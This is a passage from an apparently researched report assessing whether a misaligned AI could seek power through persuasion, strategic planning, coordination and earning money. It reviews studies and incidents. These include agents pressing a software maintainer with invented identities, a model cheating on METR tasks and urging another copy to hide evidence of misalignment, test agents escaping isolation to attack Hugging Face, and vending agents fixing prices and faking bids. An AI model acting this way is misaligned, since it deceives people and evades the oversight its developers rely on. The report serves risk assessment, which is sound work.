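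An average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved 12 points, or that one person in five moved 60 points and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides, so researchers sometimes also count the people who went from opposition to support. They sometimes also contact participants again weeks or months later, or give them a chance to act, for example by donating some of their pay.

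### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong reasons to try hard. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

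The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. One group was selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten positions themselves and were each paid for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The top performers in every group except the ordinary online workers could win up to £1,000.

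| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes only from the experiment with the coached debaters, and the others come from all three experiments combined. The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who had opposed a position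 at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims changed more minds. The AI can give people far more reasons in a quarter of an hour than a good debater can, so it may be more persuasive without understanding people any better.

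The set-up probably helped the AI somewhat, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a campaign office would allow. Everyone was also writing to a stranger, so these experiments do not test whether trust and face-to-face contact give people an advantage, as Lee thought.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. AI can therefore affect what people do with money as well as what they think, although the money here was a small bonus they had only just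 earned.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether these results support his forecast depends on what superhuman persuasion means. If it means changing more minds in a text chat than champion debaters can, AI has already done that, with models that few people would call superhuman in general. If it means talking people into things that no human could, these results don't confirm it, since the AI did no better than the debaters when it had to write at their speed.

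### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments on which changes to an AI make it more persuasive. The experiments covered 19 language models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with an AI changed opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Most of the changes to the AI added only a point or two.

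| Change to the AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

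Tailoring replies to each person had the smallest effect, although many people fear it most. It added less than one point, even when the AI knew someone's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. Picking the best reply made a small, mediocre persuader about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small models can run on a laptop, so persuasive AI does not require a large data centre that somebody could shut down.

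The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checkers, most of them AI systems whose ratings closely matched those of human professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

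These data don't show a gap as large as the one between adult and child that Bengio and colleagues had in mind, and the trend with computing power gives little reason to expect one soon. Persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so at that rate another 16 points would take ten billion times as much. Among the leading companies' own models, which each company trains in its own way, persuasiveness had no reliable trend with size.

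Later training could increase persuasiveness much faster. The researchers estimated that the best combination they found would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. They built the model that picks replies from about 56,000 conversations, and a company whose assistant talks to millions of people could collect far more.

### Manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied persuasion that gets around people's judgement instead of giving them reasons they can check. They used the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave some copies of the model a hidden goal and told them to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises. Other copies had the same kind of goal but were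 told not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of interacting with the model.

In the experiments, people considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Afterwards they could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus they believed was real. The AI was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to invest bonus money. It was less effective on public policy and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held.

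This ranking does not necessarily mean that people are more gullible about money than about medicine, because the AI was compared with health cards that were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other consumers. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. Results in India also usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. An AI that is good at influencing people's investments could therefore be bad at influencing a minister, or the reverse.

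The most important finding for oversight is that the copies instructed to manipulate were about as successful at changing beliefs and behaviour as the other copies, even though they used manipulative techniques more often. On public policy, they used at least one such technique in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for the other copies. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. An investigator who searched an AI adviser's messages for threats and flattery, but not for a pattern in its recommendations, might find nothing wrong with a very influential adviser.

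### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the effect on opinions does not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their debate experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and a second chance to donate about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that second decision.

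Studies with shorter follow-ups are more alarming. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements after about two weeks, but only 47 people remained in the study by then, and two weeks is too short to show that a change will last for years.

If a change in opinion kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

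That small part could matter if an AI talked to the same people repeatedly. If each conversation left a lasting effect of 1.9 points, ten conversations would leave 19 points if the effects added up, but only 1.9 if each later conversation just renewed the first effect. The follow-up cannot distinguish these cases, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work. *Talk2AI* (2026) may help, since it contains records of 770 Italians who discussed one topic with an AI in each of four weekly sessions.

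### From opinions to actions

If an AI needed people's labour, their actions would matter more to it than their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

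But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the two were practically uncorrelated. An approach based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures, although it still increased signing by 16.2 points. An approach that let the AI mix several techniques, such as asking for small commitments first and helping people plan when to act, increased signing by 23.7 points. This weakens any attempt to predict what people would do for an AI from experiments that measured only their opinions.

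The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed, but got action mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to seek out people who partly agreed with it than to convert its opponents. That would make recruitment easier than the average results suggest, because the AI would not need to persuade average people. But its helpers would have to do something much harder than sign a petition. An official who secretly disabled an audit, for example, could lose her job or go to prison.

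### Crowds, key people and long relationships

An AI could seek power by persuading a large part of the public, persuading a few people in important positions, or becoming someone's trusted adviser over months or years. The experiments provide the most evidence about the first, because the participants were members of the public, mainly paid survey workers. Most talked to the AI about politics or charity.

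Even there, the number of people an AI can reach limits its effect on public opinion. If an AI held such a conversation with 5% of a country's adults and moved each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by only about 0.6 points. Months later, with 1.9 points of the effect left on each person, the average shift would be about 0.1 points. Researchers paid the participants in the experiments, and most voters will not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. Opponents can also use AI to argue back. If both sides reached the same people with equally good systems, much of the effect might cancel out.

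These limits apply less to an AI that people already use. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A misaligned assistant would therefore not have to pay anyone to listen. If rival campaigns used the same company's model, that model could also argue slightly better for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the companies that supply such systems.

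Persuading a few key people is closer to the takeovers that Bengio and colleagues describe, but none of these experiments tested it. A general or a central banker has expert staff, legal duties and colleagues who would notice a sudden change of mind. But an AI could prepare for months to persuade one such person. The average effect on thousands of strangers is weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade a particular official to break a particular rule.

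One real incident involved this kind of persuasion. In August 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into open-source software. It invented online identities and used them to press the software's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

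One refusal is weak evidence about how persuasive such an agent is, since a method that works nine times in ten will still sometimes fail on the first attempt. The agent also may not have believed it was dealing with a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test with the same Anthropic model and found that it often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The incident is better evidence of what an AI might be willing to try than of whether it would work.

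An AI could repeat the same attempt with many people. If it had a 1% chance of persuading any one maintainer and approached 100 of them, it would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one. But if each maintainer also had a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than 1%.

The adviser in the earlier thought experiment relied on trust built up over months, which researchers have only begun to study. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it remembered them or knew about their lives. If that held over longer periods, an adviser might gain trust mainly by talking with someone every day. But five days is short, and everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the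 study cannot show what would have happened without one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial, in which 1,400 Americans were assigned to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The flattering AI made interacting with other people feel like more effort and less satisfying. A minister whose AI adviser always agreed with her might also find her human critics more tiring and consult them less. Losing those rival sources of advice could matter more than anything the AI argued.

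Some evidence suggests that people do not simply do what an AI tells them. Akbulut and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, but rarely adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly. This tendency protects people from bad arguments, but much less from a capable adviser with good arguments for a harmful policy.

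### What would show that persuasion can replace robots

For persuasion to replace robots, an AI would have to get people to keep working for its goals against their own interests, even after someone had warned them. A larger effect on opinion polls would not be enough. Most workers would carry on for their wages, so the AI would mainly need to influence the people who could order them to stop and those who might have to enforce that order.

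A relevant experiment would recruit people who have done such jobs, including civil servants, auditors and power-station managers, and give them an AI adviser for several months in a realistic exercise. Some participants' advisers would have a hidden goal, such as weakening the rules on their own supervision. An independent auditor would later present evidence that the advice was slanted. The researchers would count how many people approved a measure that broke their written instructions, how many reported the adviser, and how many still followed it after the warning. Other participants would have a skilled human adviser with the same hidden goal, to test whether the AI was more dangerous than a dishonest human.

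If a large majority in key posts kept following the AI after the warning, even with a rival AI arguing the other side, that would be strong evidence that a takeover could rely on people to act for it while robots were scarce. But people in an exercise don't risk their careers or their country, so they might approve things they would refuse in real life. If most of them refused anyway, that would be more reassuring than any of the current results about paid volunteers and £1 donations.

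## What measurements of strategic planning show

An AI that could persuade officials would still have to work out which ones to approach, in what order, and what to do when one refused. Suppose the adviser from the earlier thought experiment wants a country to drop its limits on new data centres. It has to keep that aim through years of other work and at least one change of government. It has to forecast who will run the energy ministry next year, because persuading a minister who is about to lose her job achieves nothing. It has to guess how the regulator and the opposition will respond to each proposal. If parliament votes a bill down, the adviser needs another way to get the same result. Since different copies of the system advise different ministries, their advice has to fit together without making the common aim obvious.

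Researchers have tested something close to each of these abilities, but mostly one at a time, and in settings where failure has no consequences for the AI.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the most widely used measure of AI performance on long tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it can complete at a stated success rate.

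METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An AI system attempts each task six times. METR plots its successes against the human times and fits a curve, which slopes downwards because AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

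The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. A curve with b = 1 passes through both points, and it makes the following predictions.

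| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 29% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 0.8% |

The last two rows extend the curve far beyond the tasks that METR can measure well, and the true figures could be higher because 16 hours is a lower bound. They still show why an AI with a 16-hour horizon is far from being able to carry out a year-long plan reliably.

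A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so the AI may do much better or worse on a particular task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of just over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

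METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals a new problem. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence that an AI can keep to a goal and recover from technical setbacks. The horizon may understate what the adviser could do, because METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A lobbyist's year is mostly short jobs, such as writing a briefing or arranging a meeting. An AI that could do these jobs and kept good notes might need long-range judgement only a few times a year.

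### Why the latest values are uncertain

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, the results for strong models depend heavily on a few successes, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

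The ranges are wide even below that level. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across many models is steadier than any one value. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 in METR's original data, and has doubled about every three months since 2024 on the enlarged test.

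The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the longer tasks in the original test were hacking puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do. A company could raise its model's score by training it on more tasks like these, without making it better at planning in general.

Cheating has made the figures still harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, the model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any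 of these a robust measurement.

Which figure to use depends partly on what someone wants to know. An employer wants the work done as instructed, so a cheating attempt is a failure. Someone worried about a takeover has a reason to count at least some of the cheating as success, because an AI seeking power would also look for routes its supervisors had not thought of. But a loophole in a test program is much simpler than one in a constitution, and no opponent is trying to close it.

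*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of METR's measurements, based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

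The models did worse on tasks in the same round that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people. Neither task is about politics, but deciding which test is worth building is closer to strategy than fixing a program is, because no automatic check can show whether the AI chose well.

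### What AI systems manage in real work

Naam argues that the time horizon badly exaggerates what AI can do outside a test. He uses figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. By his reading, AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's measurements would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He first read OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026 as showing a flat horizon of about 15 minutes. With data up to October, he now sees some growth, but far less than METR's trend predicts.

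Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but don't know the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may do the same job up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as five hours might count as half an hour inside OpenAI. That could explain a factor of 10 in OpenAI's gap, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that AI completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success on long tasks thus at least doubled while, on Naam's reading, the 80% horizon grew only slowly. Both can be true if AI systems often fail at short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing what a colleague agreed last week.

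Employees also choose which tasks to give AI. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that researchers were giving AI increasingly complex tasks. If this year's half-hour tasks are harder than last year's, a flat success rate could hide an improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but those tasks don't involve the missing context and vague instructions that make ordinary work difficult.

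Naam's figures are more reassuring if the AI can't retry failed steps. An AI that can retry unnoticed may do very well with a 46% success rate, because four independent attempts would give it a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. But an AI that brings a bad proposal to a cabinet minister may not get a second meeting. For steps like that, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% one. Even 80% is low, because an AI with that success rate would get ten such steps right in a row only about 11% of the time.

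### Opponents who respond

Unlike a software bug, a regulator who suspects manipulation can adapt to defeat the AI and warn others. He can mislead the AI about his plans, change the rules or call the police, so a plan that worked once may fail the next time because its first use put him on guard.

METR's tasks leave this out by design. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which makes the results comparable. According to Newsroom America's summary, the same features make it easy to train AI on such tasks by rewarding success. This training is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to appear. For example, a campaign to change a government's policy on data centres might take five years to succeed, and even then nobody could be sure which of its steps had helped.

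METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths varied widely between activities. We therefore can't infer from a 16-hour horizon in software whether the horizon in political strategy is a month or ten minutes.

Board games offer a limited test of planning against opponents. Diplomacy is particularly relevant because its seven players negotiate in private, cannot enforce promises, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Chance plays no part after the countries are assigned, and a player who can't find allies usually loses. In 2022, Meta entered a program called CICERO in 40 games of an anonymous online league. CICERO combined a planner, which predicted what everyone would do and chose moves, with a language model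 that wrote messages to suit the plan. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

CICERO succeeded more through its moves than through its negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between people and CICERO in 2024 and found that it consistently outplayed people but had limited ability to deceive and persuade them. Meta built CICERO specifically for this game, but in 2025 Duffy and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could play the full game without special training, and that larger models did best. Their models competed mainly with other models, so the results rank the AIs against each other but don't measure how well the best would do against an experienced human negotiator.

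A Diplomacy player also knows all the rules, sees every piece on the board and knows who the opponents are. The adviser in the data-centre example might not even know that a junior auditor had become suspicious.

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each could announce one intention and then do something else. The models bluffed, and they wrote at length about what the other side believed and would do next. In one passage, Claude, playing a great power in decline, reasoned that its rival had the advantage because "they're willing to accept higher risks than I am", and it chose to de-escalate. In another, also playing a declining power, it decided that its larger arsenal gave it the advantage and launched an expanded nuclear campaign.

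Claude may have made opposite choices in the same role because it adapted sensibly to different opponents, or because its judgement was unstable. GPT-5.2 is a clearer example of a model failing to recover from setbacks in the simulation. In crises without a deadline, it held back, its opponents escalated further, and its weaker position made the next round worse. Payne calls this a self-reinforcing losing pattern.

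He also thinks the results support the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as escalation stays under control. This support is weak, because the models had probably learned from Kahn's work and decades of commentary on it, and may have been following what they had read. The models did not play against people, and losing a simulated war had no consequences for them. The crisis also depended on threats of force, which the adviser could not make. The results are better evidence that models can reason about an opponent's beliefs than that their reasoning would defeat a real opponent.

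### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which people and programs assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Its scoring rewards forecasters for being more accurate than the others. In simplified form, with two forecasters and one forecast each, the score is

100 × ln(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the forecaster and the rival gave to what actually happened. If one says 80%, the other says 60% and the event happens, the first gains about 29 points. If it doesn't happen, the first loses about 69 points, because the comparison is now between 20% and 40%. Boldness therefore pays only if it is justified.

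AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The best AI in the site's summer 2025 cup, built by the British start-up Mantic, came eighth, and in 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal cups. A single win against a large field partly reflects luck, since many of the questions in a season depend on the same few events. A program can also update every forecast daily without getting tired or bored, which helps in a tournament that rewards keeping up with the news, and the adviser would have the same advantage.

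A tournament does not test whether a forecaster can use its predictions to change anything. Metaculus chooses the questions, while a strategist has to notice which questions matter. More importantly, a tournament forecast normally has no effect on the event. The adviser would need to predict what would happen if it recommended a new energy minister and what would happen if it kept quiet. It could check only one of these forecasts, so it would learn slowly from its mistakes. People who suspected what it was doing might also act to make its forecasts wrong.

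### Coordination among many copies

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs. Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* that in widely used programming products, one agent can already supervise several others, each with its own part of a project. However, a person sets the task in these products and can inspect the result.

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a much larger scale without being asked to. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that agents OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

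This is the best evidence so far that large numbers of agents can organise themselves around a shared project without human direction, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so to seek power. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored, an aim closely tied to the task OpenAI had given them. The attack lasted days, not years, and the agents left a record detailed enough for investigators to count their messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents about a week after it ended.

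In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR mentions an incident in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such fairly open misbehaviour, but said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Copies of an AI that want the same thing would find it easier to cooperate than human conspirators do, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 human analysts each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a minister, a majority would almost never be wrong. A hundred copies with the same information and the same blind spot might all misjudge the minister.

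They would also have to keep the same goal while the system was updated and replaced. Clark warns developers that if errors compounded, a method of controlling AI that is 99.9% accurate would be only about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. A misaligned AI that designed its own successors would have the same difficulty passing on its goals, and over a takeover lasting decades, this could matter as much as any human opposition.

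### A closer test

The exercise proposed for persuasion, in which experienced officials get an adviser with a hidden goal, could test all five abilities if the officials could act against the adviser. Over several weeks, a group of AI copies would advise different ministries in a simulated government and try to get a limit on data centres lifted. The human players would know that some advice might be slanted, and they could investigate, mislead the advisers or change the rules. The AI copies' results would again be compared with those of teams of skilled people.

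Before each move, the AI would privately record what it expected to happen with and without that move. Halfway through, the organisers would arrange a setback the AI could not have foreseen, such as its closest ally resigning. Judges who did not know which advisers were AI would then decide whether the limit was really gone, and whether the other players could have restored it once they learned of the plan.

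Such a test would be expensive. If human teams succeeded in 50% of their games and AI teams in 70%, the organisers would need about 90 games with each type of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 experienced players in every game, they would have to fill 3,600 places for several weeks each. Replacing most of the players with AI would make the test affordable, but it would then measure how well AI outwits other AI, as most existing contests already do.

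## Economic agency: earning money, hiring people and directing their work

An AI can use persuasion and planning to get physical work done only if somebody agrees to do it, and the usual way to get strangers to agree is to pay them. A homeowner who needs a wall moved hires a builder, who does not have to share her aims or even know them. An AI that could hire people in this way would not need robots for such work, so economic agency bears more directly on premise 2 than any other ability in the non-physical route.

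The AI would have to earn and keep money, make contracts, hire people, and direct them well enough to get the result it needed. Workers could replace robots only if the AI could guide their physical work with instructions sent through a phone or a screen.

### Who owns an AI's money

The law does not let an AI system own property, so a person or company has to stand in for it. The AI cannot sue a builder who takes its money and does no work, or a stand-in who keeps the money.

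Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around this. Anyone who has the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. The AI can therefore control the money without owning it, which may be enough to pay a programmer abroad but is not enough to rent a warehouse from a landlord who wants a signature.

An AI that already works for a company has an easier option, which is to use the company's bank accounts, contracts and staff. In the real-money tests described below, a company sponsored the AI in this way. A sponsor can cancel the AI's bank card at any moment, but would hesitate if it were earning a lot from the AI.

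### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, partly because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A second AI program stocks the machine on request, a job that a person or robot would do in real life. The test therefore assumes that physical work gets done whenever the agent asks for it properly.

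The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One human volunteer, who tried the task once for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not arrived and decided that the business had failed. When the daily fee was still being charged, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that went wrong, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's working memory filled up.

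A later, harder version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives the first three scores below, and TechFeed gives the record that Claude Opus 5 set in July 2026.

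| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but behaved better. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it. In a version of the test where several AI systems compete, it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that Opus 5 made up supplier bids. Real customers and suppliers might complain, sue or go elsewhere, so such conduct might earn less in a real market than in the simulation. Opus 5, the best solo performer, came second in July's competitive round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about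 $7,400.

In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation, an agent manages a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse. It must pay for each restocking visit and judge when a visit is worth the money. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. Deciding when to send someone to refill a machine is about the simplest way to manage physical labour, so this result is evidence that current agents could not organise a large workforce unaided.

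### A shop in an office

Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic also tested the idea with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees persuade it to sell tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The business now rarely had a losing week, and it had opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure requiring the AI to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI chief executive, which Anthropic added to impose discipline, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused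 them. Anthropic suspects that the chief executive had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model.

The second phase also tested contracts and hiring, mostly by accident. An employee proposed that the shop agree on January's onion price in advance, and both AI agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts, the AI shopkeeper offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It didn't know which offers it was allowed to make. The wage was below California's minimum, and the AI had no authority to employ anyone.

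It was also bad at keeping its money when people tried to take it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An AI that used its money to seek power would face people far more determined than these reporters.

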